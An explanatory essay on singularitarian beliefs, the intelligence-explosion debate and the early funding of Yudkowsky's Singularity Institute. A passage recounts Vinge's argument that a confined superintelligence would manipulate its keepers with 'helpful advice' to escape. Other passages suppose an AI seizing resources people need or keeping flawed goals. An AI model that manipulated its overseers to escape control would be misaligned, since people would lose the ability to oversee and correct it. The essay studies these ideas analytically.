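# Singularitarian beliefs and the funding of superintelligent AI

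## What singularitarians believe, and how belief leads to giving

Singularitarianism is the belief that people will probably build machines far more intelligent than themselves, that these machines will transform human life, and that people should act now to bring this about or make it go well. Believers call the transformation the singularity, a term from mathematics for a point where a function breaks down, often because its value grows without limit. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and most singularitarians expect the first one to be an AI system.

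In 1991 Mark Plus, a member of a futurist group called the Extropians, used "singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of the singularity. The word later narrowed to people who act on that belief, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, used it in this sense in his *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000. Singularitarians have mostly acted by donating to research institutes, investing in AI companies, founding some of them, and leaving other careers to work on AI. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that the singularity had arrived.

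### From belief to money

Plenty of people think superintelligence possible and have never given a dollar on account of it. Getting from the thought to the gift takes a chain of claims, and a person can accept some of them and balk at the next:

1. Machines can match human intelligence.
2. Such machines will quickly improve themselves, or design better successors.
3. The result could be enormously good or enormously bad.
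4. What people do beforehand changes which of the two happens.
5. Therefore people who can help should give money or work now.

People can donate without being certain of all this. Someone who gives each of the four factual claims a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones above it are true, gives all four together about a 24 percent chance. Whether that is enough to justify a gift depends on the stakes and on how much the gift can change the odds. Believers have usually decided by expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. If the outcomes include human extinction and the end of disease, a tiny change in the odds can outweigh a certain benefit elsewhere.

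The claim that people can influence the outcome therefore matters to a donor as much as any forecast about machines. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, said there would be no point in trying to intervene if the outcome were predetermined. Someone who believes the outcome is fixed has no reason to give money to change it, whether they expect paradise or extinction.

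The chain does not settle what the money should buy. Several beliefs favour building sooner, including the belief that people need superintelligent AI. The statistician I. J. Good, who shaped most later discussion, began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

Another such belief is that great intelligence brings goodness with it. Yudkowsky held it at seventeen. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, posted to the Extropians' mailing list in November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) explained why he thought this was safe. He reasoned that a sufficiently intelligent mind will question the justification of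 every goal it has, and so will look for a goal that justifies itself. Superintelligences would know if human lives had objective meaning, and if they had none, he did not, ethically speaking, care whether the machines ground people up for spare atoms. He warned against building in rules like the "Laws of Robotics" because they could backfire. Someone who reasons this way will see harm in delay and very little benefit in caution.

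Without the assumption that intelligence brings goodness, the same forecast is a reason for caution. Yudkowsky later argued that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original goals, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. If so, the goals of the first self-improving mind may determine the future, and a mistake in them would be permanent. The Singularity Institute attributed the danger to indifference rather than hatred, since an AI could divert scarce resources that people need to live.

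The prospect of fast self-improvement strengthens both cases, because it brings the benefits forward and leaves no time to notice and repair an error. The belief that nobody can stop the research also strengthens both. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military and even artistic advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Readers who accept this and think all builders equally safe may as well hurry. If they trust only careful builders, they have a reason to fund a careful project that can win the race, so people who fear superintelligent AI can end up paying for its development.

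### Machines that design machines

Rapid self-improvement is the least familiar and most disputed link in the chain. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it.

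Later writers have often left out the proviso. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also expected it to consist of vast artificial neural circuitry, which fairly describes the large AI systems of the 2020s.

The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if each machine can design a better one, an explosion is not guaranteed, because the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, which designs one 5 percent better, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines keep improving, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. If each machine is instead 10 percent better than the last, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as good as the first. The argument therefore needs what the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that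 an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes Chalmers on this point and accepts that the question is open and quantitative.

Vinge presented his version at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer might "wake up", a large network might do so, or people might become superhuman through close links with computers or through biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected change to be fast, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster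 still would bring a future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

Good had hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge thought a superintelligent machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He compared confining it to locking a person in a house under masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge also considered building rules into the machine, but concluded that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unfettered rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models. The first argument is a thought experiment and shows only that confinement is hard to guarantee. The second is a prediction about markets, and it depends on how much ability the safety rules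 would remove.

Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons do far more computation than most people think, the computers of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the complexity of further design. But he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. He still thought people could influence how it happens, which gives believers a reason to donate. He compared it to an avalanche, which nobody can stop but small things can start, and said people are free to set the initial conditions. He admitted that the right nudge may not be clear, and much of the later history of singularitarian giving is an argument about what it is.

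### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, put numbers on the feedback loop, starting from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year and a half or two years. Yudkowsky assumed that human researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AIs as capable as those researchers do the work, the first doubling still takes two years. But the AIs then run on the faster computers, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) quotes the essay's central passage in *Can Intelligence Explode?* and finds it the most compelling argument for a singularity.

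The intervals form a geometric series, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, whose sum is 4. After ten doublings the AIs think 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and infinitely many more doublings follow in the roughly day and a half that remains of the four years. Hutter points out that, if the argument holds, Moore's law predicts its own breakdown through acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

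The argument holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought. Hutter expects physics to rule out a literal infinity, but says today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the result could still look like one. The argument also requires research to consist entirely of thinking. Chip designers have to build factories, run experiments and wait for results, and thinking faster doesn't remove those delays. Suppose that every doubling also needs six months of factory time that nobody can shorten. Ten doublings then take nine years instead of four, and the pace settles at roughly one doubling every six months. That would be very fast by any historical standard, but it is ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches infinity in a finite time.

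The argument works only if computing speed is what limits the research, and Yudkowsky himself later doubted that it was. In a blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much Moore's law would change if engineers at the chip maker Intel used much slower or much faster computers. He guessed that a doubling would take nineteen months with the slower computers and seventeen with the faster ones, instead of eighteen.

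The economist Robin Hanson had already attacked the argument on historical grounds in a September 1998 exchange on the Extropians' list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He said that if more thinking shortened the doubling time in proportion, there should be historical evidence of it. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not fallen to match. Nor would anyone expect doubling the number of hardware researchers next year to halve it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback and that it was not plausible as an actual scenario. He still thought it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson's evidence counts against the literal argument, but it is less relevant to minds that become better at research, since adding people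 doesn't make each of them cleverer. The two men resumed the debate at much greater length in 2008.

Even if speed did grow explosively, intelligence might not grow with it. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years in a short time, would gain any human insight. Hutter imagines a simulated world in which minds and their surroundings speed up together. The inhabitants would notice nothing, and outside observers would see only a blur.

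### One equation, several futures

A simple growth model gathers most of this dispute into a single number. Let I stand for the intelligence of the best AI systems and write

dI/dt = cI^k

The left side is the rate at which intelligence grows. The constant c sets the overall pace, and the exponent k sets how strongly each gain feeds back into further gains. When I doubles, the rate of improvement doubles if k = 1, quadruples if k = 2, and rises by only about 41 percent if k = 0.5. Start with I = 1 and let c = 0.5 per year. For k = 1 the solution is e^(ct). For any other k it is

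I = [1 + (1 − k)ct]^(1/(1 − k))

When k is greater than 1, the bracket shrinks to zero after 1/((k − 1)c) years, and at that moment I becomes infinite.

| k | I after 1 year | I after 10 years | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 12 | Grows for ever, by a shrinking percentage each year |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 58 | Grows for ever, by a shrinking percentage each year |
| 1 | 1.65 | 148 | Grows by 65 percent every year |
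| 1.1 | 1.67 | 1,024 | Infinite after 20 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | none | Infinite after 2 years |

Yudkowsky's speed argument is the case k = 2 with c = 0.25, which gives his four years. The infinities represent growth that keeps outpacing any fixed percentage rate. They are not forecasts, because a limit from outside the model would stop the growth first. People who expect a slow change and people who expect a sudden one can therefore agree about nearly everything except k. Early data will not easily settle that disagreement, because the three middle rows differ by less than 3 percent after one year, though by a factor of almost 18 after ten.

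A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives computer chess as a reason to expect weak feedback. Over more than 30 years, computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially, while the Elo ratings of chess programs, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line. But a lead of 100 Elo points always means the same expected score, 64 percent, so the rating works like a logarithm. If we measure progress by the odds of beating a fixed opponent instead, the same straight line becomes an exponential curve. The chess record is good evidence against a runaway in chess, but it does not show which scale is right for intelligence.

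Yudkowsky's 2013 paper compared AI to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron releases on average. He sorted views of AI by how large they took the corresponding return on intelligence to be. In a "fizzle", each extra unit of work brings so much less than the last that reinvesting the gains soon achieves almost nothing. In a "combustion", AIs join a world economy that has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. In an "explosion", one AI reinvests in its own hardware and software and pulls away from everyone else.

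Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence for an intelligence explosion. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* as from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, so brains apparently did not become drastically harder to improve. People then made all their later discoveries, including farming and science, without being able to use them to make their brains larger or faster. An AI could use its discoveries to improve itself in this way. Yudkowsky called his own summary of the fossil evidence incredibly oversimplified. His inference is also open to doubt, because a problem's difficulty for natural selection may be a poor guide to its difficulty for engineers or machines.

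Intelligence may also have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy exists, and no superintelligence could play better. Hutter helped define a general measure of intelligence, an agent's average success across all possible environments. It runs from zero to one, and no real computer can reach the theoretical maximum. He doubts that humans are anywhere near the top but says he cannot rule it out. If they are, k could be large for a while and the whole explosion would still be small.

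The evidence available in the 1990s did little to narrow down the value of k, and measurements from inside AI companies became available only in the 2020s, so a donor in 1998 had to rely on argument.

### The Extropians

In the 1990s, economists, programmers, novelists and teenagers debated the singularity on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, who want technology to lift the limits on human lifespan and ability. Hal Finney, a programmer, opened one thread by asking whether butterflies understand humans. He decided that they do a little, since they know enough to fly away, and that people might likewise be able to predict a few simple things about superintelligences. Damien Sullivan argued that the singularity had already happened, because a company like Boeing makes things that no single mind can grasp.

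In September 1998 Hanson complained that many people on the list saw big, fast change coming, but "few seem to agree on what that is or why ...". He proposed that everyone examine one definite claim, Vinge's. Vinge replied that he was making two claims: superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues, and progress after that will be harder to understand than any before it. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might be hard, taking days or months, or soft, taking years or decades. If he had to bet, he would bet first on a very hard takeoff. His second choice was no singularity at all, because programmers might never master the complexity of software. Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle," and gave up on the project. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and was unwilling to defend his opinions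 about how soon and how fast.

Yudkowsky, just nineteen, answered with a parody of the King James Bible in which each man sees the singularity in terms of his own profession, so the economist sees economics and the nanotechnologist sees nanotechnology. The criticism was fair, and it also applied to Yudkowsky, who appears in the parody as a "cognitive engineer" exalting intelligence above all other things.

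Yudkowsky also wrote about the subject in earnest. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, from that same month, he looked forward to the morning when "the greatest hacker of them all" would finish the program. He told the list he believed the singularity would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it." Given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a machine of superhuman scientific ability running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

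He had no evidence for this beyond his own confidence, and the argument over growth rates gave nobody else a reason to share it. But his boast gave donors a specific project to fund, with a person, a budget and a deadline, which Vinge's avalanche could not.

### Kurzweil's singularity

Most of the public learned the word "singularity" in another sense, through the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil uses it to mean a rapid acceleration of technological progress as a whole. He expects AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that Kurzweil rated his own past predictions 86 percent accurate and that some independent estimates were much lower.

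Kurzweil's usage is older than it might seem. Vinge traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who, by a colleague's account, had spoken of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. The Extropians' FAQ once defined it differently, as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down.

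Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the main uses of the word "singularity" into three schools. Kurzweil's school expects change to accelerate along smooth curves, which makes the dates of future inventions predictable. Vinge's expects an event horizon beyond which nobody can predict anything, because predicting a smarter mind would take a mind as smart. Good's, to which Yudkowsky assigned himself, expects an intelligence explosion. The three schools support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the computers of 2099 assumes both that the future is predictable, contrary to Vinge, and that smarter minds will not speed up progress, contrary to Good.

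The difference affects giving. Kurzweil counted as a singularitarian anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, which doesn't require spending anything. If progress follows a smooth curve and the date is more or less fixed, the sensible response is to stay healthy until 2045. The Singularity Institute saw AI as mainly a software problem that would require new insight and that Moore's law would not solve. On that view, superintelligence will not be built, or made safe, unless someone pays particular people to work out how.

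## 1999 to 2005: from building superintelligence quickly to building it friendly

In September 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he could build a superhuman machine, given a big enough project. By July 2000 people could pay an organisation to do it. In between, he started a mailing list for singularitarians and, on 1 January 2000, when he was twenty, published two long documents. One defined what a singularitarian was, and the other set out what singularitarians should build, in what order and for how much. Over the next five years he and his backers still aimed to build the first superintelligence themselves, but they changed their minds about how such a machine would come to be good, which gave them a reason to wait.

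### A word for people who act

By his own account, Yudkowsky asked Mark Plus, who had coined "singularitarian", for ownership of the word, and Plus agreed. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then redefined the word to mean someone who "acts to increase the chance of a Singularity".

In an early draft he had tried to make every principle a strict test that would work even for AIs that shared the cause. Most then needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting, and he kept only four as definitions. He offered the rest as descriptions of majority opinion, which people could reject and still be singularitarians.

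The principle called Singularity concerns what people expect to happen. Some singularitarians pictured faster economic growth that would end hunger, and others pictured a planet rebuilt as computers. Yudkowsky thought these differences should have little effect on how people divide their efforts, though he admitted that in practice the future people imagine does influence them. He was right only about people who agree on what will cause the Singularity, since those who expect the smooth technological progress Kurzweil described have much less reason to fund an AI programmer.

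Helping when a chance turns up satisfies the principle of activism 25 percent, looking for chances 50 percent, and planning and creating them 80 percent. In 2000, many singularitarians could do little but wait for something to do, and Yudkowsky hoped a new institute would change that.

Ultratechnology requires the singularity to be a natural event that people bring about through technology rather than magic. A singularitarian can have religious motives, and even expect the singularity to set off Armageddon, as long as those beliefs do not affect the engineering.

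The principle of globalism excludes anyone who wants a singularity only for themselves, such as a person who hopes to be the first human mind copied into a computer and to leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky compared the word "singularitarian" to "libertarian", which describes someone who wants liberty for a whole society, whatever their reasons. Because the principle requires only that everyone share the same fate, people who believed that superintelligence would exterminate humanity could still qualify, provided they expected it to exterminate them too.

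Most singularitarians hoped for what Yudkowsky called Apotheosis, in which every human being would live forever and keep growing in intelligence and strength of personality. He pointed out that 150,000 people die every day, and wrote that he could look any abused child or starving beggar in the eye because he was working to stop all of it permanently. He acknowledged that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people, and might break them up for spare atoms. Even a singularity certain to kill everyone "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", he wrote, because he thought it less pointless to die creating something better than to die of old age or in a war. He also thought delay would condemn many living people to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live until Apotheosis.

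The oddest principle for donors was Independence. If Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out his plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI, Yudkowsky denied that Alice is Bob's patron or that Bob owes her gratitude. Alice is using Bob to pursue her own goal, just as Carol is using him to spend more time writing AIs. Yudkowsky admitted the idea was controversial and might reflect his own philosophy more than anyone else's. It makes a donation resemble an investment, except that the donor owns nothing and the return is a change in the world.

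### The race against nanotechnology

On the same day, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which describes how to get from the technology of 2000 to a seed AI. This program would be less able than a human at first but built to redesign itself. Yudkowsky's announcement, *SITE* (2000), gave 2010 as the target date if work began soon, and in the Plan he said 2005 would be better. These dates were deadlines rather than forecasts, based on how long he thought the world had before more destructive technologies arrived, above all molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom.

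He had estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened and none of the others came first. His dates were 2010 or earlier for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI, and 2040 for uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. Nanotechnology would therefore arrive at least ten years before the others. He expected powerful organisations to develop its military uses as fast as they could and immediately exploit them through blackmail or attack, which he thought might kill everyone. He believed a superintelligence could prevent this if it existed first. He also thought AI was comparatively easy to speed up, whereas uploading was too far behind.

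The case for haste therefore depended on the threat of nanotechnological war, which was weakly supported. Yudkowsky conceded that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or how long each would last. He still treated the 2010 deadline as real, and concluded that nobody could "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get." Neither the weapons nor the seed AI had appeared by the end of that year.

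He explained choices of this kind by expected value. In his illustration, one action leads to nanowar with a probability of 30 percent and to the singularity with a probability of 50 percent, while another leads to them with probabilities of 20 and 45 percent. Let V be the value of the singularity and L the loss from a nanowar, and count every other outcome as zero. The two actions are then worth

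0.50V − 0.30L and 0.45V − 0.20L

and the second is better whenever L is more than half of V. Yudkowsky said that he never did the arithmetic himself, because getting the quantities right to within an order of magnitude was enough to give clear advice. What he took from it was that an effort's importance depends on how far it shifts the probabilities, however high or low they are to begin with.

Yudkowsky rejected the alternative of slowing nanotechnology down, under a principle he called Nonsuppression. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for a law against AI. He also argued that for every person who loved one technology and feared another, there was probably someone who felt the reverse, so the two would sabotage each other. Two decades later, his institute called for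 a halt to the development of advanced AI.

If nanotechnology came first anyway, he wanted survival stations in space and a seed AI designed in advance. The AI would run on the new, far faster computers and use brute force to make up for its lack of intelligence.

### A mind in stages

Yudkowsky thought a mind too complex for any single team with realistic funding, so he planned to give most of the work away. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software, which anyone can read, use and improve, and companies would build an industry on top of it, as they had done with the World Wide Web. In simplified form, Yudkowsky expected these steps:

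1. Volunteers write the first versions of Flare, a programming language, and Aicore, an AI architecture to which other programmers can add a module for any subject, such as chess or cash flow.
2. Programmers use Aicore to find bugs and write software more cheaply, and companies invest in better versions because it saves them money.
3. Copies of Aicore all over the world swap the rules of thumb they have learned through a common pool.
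4. The modules for handling programs become good enough to translate any language into any other, including raw machine code, so an AI can read and optimise all of its own code.
5. The modules learn to connect with one another without a programmer to link them.
6. A research team turns the best version of Aicore into a full seed AI on a supercomputer, and it improves itself past human intelligence.

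He did not expect an intelligence explosion before the final stage. He thought a program that optimises its own code would end up superbly optimised but still lack the creativity needed for a new design with a new purpose. He also worried that the shared pool might yield all its easy gains in the first two days and nothing interesting after that. Sceptics of the intelligence explosion expect such diminishing returns, and he counted on better design in the final stage to overcome them.

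The commercial part of the scheme was deliberately modest. Earlier AI companies had promised to replace human experts, a promise Yudkowsky called a "sparkly minefield". He wanted AI to begin quietly, as a tool for programmers. He thought people were bad at programming because they have no part of the brain for it, and compared a programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. Information technology made up half of US capital spending, so he reasoned that making software significantly cheaper to develop would attract an industry. Each step toward a seed AI would then pay for the next.

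His evidence that such a program was possible came mostly from Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done well in areas from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt anyone had made at an artificial mind, and found this comforting because it meant there was no long history of failure. But one success was weak evidence for a ten-year plan, and the rest of the plan had not yet been built. He had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and confessed to "the sin of aggravated vaporware".

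### Whom to persuade, and what it would cost

For the safest path, Yudkowsky wanted rich singularitarians in Silicon Valley, open-source programmers who believed in seed AI, and chief executives who did not object to using it. Owners of supercomputers would have to believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when it was time to run the final program. Politicians would not interfere, and television would show no fad programmes on the subject. He asked whether this was possible and answered "Probably not." He thought that if singularitarians kept quiet about the singularity, somebody else would spread the idea.

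He therefore planned the publicity in stages. At first, singularitarians would write for readers of science fiction and technology sites, to find founders, funders, writers and brilliant programmers. He expected to need at least a thousand readers for each person who would help, or perhaps a hundred if the readers already knew about such ideas. A "Silicon Crusade" would then try to win over the technology industry. The general public would hear about it last, and if possible never as a policy question.

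Yudkowsky graded audiences by "future shock level", the most advanced technology they were comfortable with, and advised against showing people ideas more than two levels above their own. He thought a magazine article could leave out the strangest parts and send curious readers to a website for the rest, as long as the article didn't lie and nobody who went on to read the whole story would feel deceived by it. He also thought that if a government tried to ban or cripple AI research, the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground and let programmers contribute anonymously.

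The budget had four levels, which he described as guesses even to the nearest power of ten:

| Stage | Money needed | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work for nonprofit status, and a board that can accept donations |
| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| Mid-term | About $10 million | Development teams, writers, an evangelist and central offices |
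| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | The full seed AI, cognitive science research and mass publicity |

He wrote that at the top level of funding, the institute should "definitely" reach the singularity and might beat the nanotechnology deadline. He thought it needed around $100,000 to begin, and $300,000 available in all to survive for three years. He could launch the project with about $30,000 and hope for more, and a few volunteers could start very slowly with no money.

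He expected the money to come from private foundations at first and later from Silicon Valley millionaires. Foundations usually fund a particular project they choose, whereas individuals can give money for whatever matters most. He did not count on small donors, because even charities that seek small gifts typically get 80 percent of their money from a few large ones. He thought the best strategy was to find one donor so rich that "we simply don't have to worry". He rejected venture capital because investors would insist on owning the software, which would leave the project with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers.

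Yudkowsky also saw a danger in rich donors. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready to run, and the board consists of funders who thought the singularity sounded cool but never adjusted to it emotionally. They lose their nerve or demand unworkable rules like Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Although he was asking for as much as a billion dollars to decide everybody's future, Yudkowsky wanted the engineers to decide how to program the machine, and wanted staff to be free to leave with the code and start again elsewhere. He also rejected a vote, whether among singularitarians or all of humanity, because he considered the questions to be about engineering rather than politics.

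### The Singularity Institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Atkinses provided the first money. Through 2006, the institute listed its main charitable purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

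Within weeks, Yudkowsky declared much of the Plan obsolete. He now believed he understood seed AI well enough for a private team to build one in three stages, with far fewer resources and no new industry. The open-source scheme became a fallback in case the problem was harder than he expected.

Supporters argued about such decisions on SL4, a mailing list opened in February 2000 and named after future shock level four. In April 2001 members discussed whether to build a seed AI in the open, how the public would react and how the institute should handle the media. Adrian Tymes, who had built complex systems, told Yudkowsky that in practice he couldn't build the system without first producing public notes detailed enough for a stranger to build it. Yudkowsky had said much the same in the Plan, where he expected every brilliant idea to attract more programmers. But publishing a working design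 also gives it to people who may use it carelessly, which matters far more to someone who thinks the wrong seed AI could kill everyone.

The institute received tax-exempt status that month, so Americans could deduct their donations from their taxable income. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky told prospective donors that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the first AI to exceed human intelligence. In the meantime, it would analyse seed AI and urge other AI projects to take friendliness seriously.

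The institute kept one part of the original Plan, a language called Flare, which it formally launched in July 2001 with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge of development and cancelled in 2003. Yudkowsky had called a simplified Flare the easiest and most conventional project on his timeline. The cancellation is little evidence about whether anyone can build a seed AI, since the new strategy did not depend on Flare, but it does show how small the institute's capacity was.

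In November 2002 the Atkinses stopped funding SIAI because of personal money problems, though they stayed on the board and still believed in the work. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that he had received $24,000 a year and lived rent-free on property they owned. He estimated that equivalent support would cost a new funder about $32,000. An earlier donor had covered the next four months. After that he would live on his savings, then look for a job that left him some energy for the singularity. He said he would consider that outcome a failure.

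He asked for leads to small foundations whose founders could make fast personal decisions. He complained that large foundations had narrow interests, slow funding cycles, and committee members who were "afraid of looking foolish to each other." He thought individuals were the most likely source of funding, but asked people to suggest ones the institute could reach, and not Bill Gates.

*SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, reports that the institute's grants from 2002 to 2004 went to Yudkowsky for AI research. The institute intended to build the first superintelligence, but at the end of 2004, four years after its founding, it had about $32,450, roughly enough to replace one man's salary and housing for a year.

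### Six lives for ten dollars

In October 2000, when the Singularity Institute was three months old, Yudkowsky tried to persuade members of the Extropians' mailing list to donate to the group's own nonprofit, the Extropy Institute. He supposed that it would spend a million dollars over its lifetime and contribute 0.01 percent to a successful singularity. With about six billion people alive, he counted that as 600,000 lives saved, or six for every ten dollars. He got the same figure by supposing that the Extropy Institute would bring the singularity forward by four days, preventing 150,000 deaths a day. He doubted that the Red Cross could save as many lives per dollar.

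The arithmetic is correct, but he gave no evidence for the hundredth of a percent or the four days. Samantha Atkins made a more basic objection. She wrote that it was not at all clear that reaching the singularity would save billions of lives rather than destroy them, and that the work had to be broader than "simply racing toward Singularity." Brian Atkins, by then a director of the Singularity Institute, replied that Yudkowsky meant a friendly singularity. He added that discussions like theirs helped, because AI researchers who had never heard them might do something clueless.

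His reply left open how much speed a donor should want. Suppose that the four days do save 600,000 lives, but that hurrying also makes the singularity slightly more likely to kill everyone. Since 600,000 is 0.01 percent of six billion, hurrying would on average kill more people than it saves if it raised that risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, even if we ignore anyone who might have been born later. Donors can treat the extra risk as zero if they believe that a superintelligence will be good whatever its makers do. Yudkowsky had begun to doubt this by 2000, and anyone who doubts it should accept a delay of many days for a small improvement in safety.

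### The change of mind

In 1996 he had trusted a superintelligence to look for a goal that justified itself. Building one quickly would be enough only if moral truths exist, a superintelligence discovers them, the discovery changes what it does, and what those truths require is good for people. If any of these conditions fails, a fast singularity may be a disaster.

Yudkowsky had begun to question the argument by April 2001, when he revised the *Principles*. He recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but now said it was unknown whether such ethics would resemble human kindness and love. He said he would not hope for an Apotheosis that went against the ultimate good, and that if there was no objective morality, Apotheosis was the meaning he would choose.

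This last possibility makes Friendly AI necessary. If no goal is self-justifying, a machine that looks for one will not find it, and will have only the goals its makers gave it, on purpose or by accident. If they want it to care about people, they have to design it to.

According to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky gave up the old belief sometime between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He called this his "naturalistic awakening". He later added the argument about Gandhi and the pill, which implies that a self-improving AI would preserve the mistakes in its goals rather than correct them. He also later described everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete", which covers both the *Principles* and the *Plan*.

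In the *Plan*, he had already wanted the later versions of Aicore to have a safe goal system, in case one of them took off early. But he had also been confident that a machine would become good without one, and he now gave up that confidence. No experiment prompted the change, since there was no seed AI to experiment on.

The shift also changed what counted as progress. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wanted singularitarians to keep Moore's law going because they would need fast computers to run a seed AI before the nanotechnology deadline. By 2004 the institute had a web page explaining "Why Moore's Law is no friend to Friendly AI research". Cheaper computing power lets people build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, and leaves less time to find out how to make it friendly.

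### What "friendly" was supposed to mean

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published in June 2001, was the first full statement of the new programme. It covers what design features and cognitive architecture would produce a benevolent AI, and how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a person's. Designers who expect a machine to resent its creators, or to grow fond of them, may be assuming it has traits that evolved in humans, even though nobody has built those traits into it.

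He wanted an AI that could match or exceed human beings at moral philosophy, rather than one that followed a list of rules or one programmer's idea of altruism. The institute planned a website called *3 Laws Unsafe* to coincide with the film *I, Robot* in July 2004, and used it to attack the popular idea that Asimov's laws would make robots moral. He also reasoned that if his own moral views had improved over the years, a machine that copied them at any one moment would be stuck with his remaining mistakes.

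In a 2004 interview for the institute's newsletter, he explained this using the examples of Gandhi, Buddha and Martin Luther King. People less good than Gandhi can still see that he is better than they are, and not just a person with strange goals, because they share his sense of what moral improvement is. An AI that also shared it could start with its programmers' flawed morals and improve on them in ways people would recognise as better. The proposal depends entirely on the AI starting with that sense. Without it, a machine might improve itself just as steadily in a direction nobody wanted.

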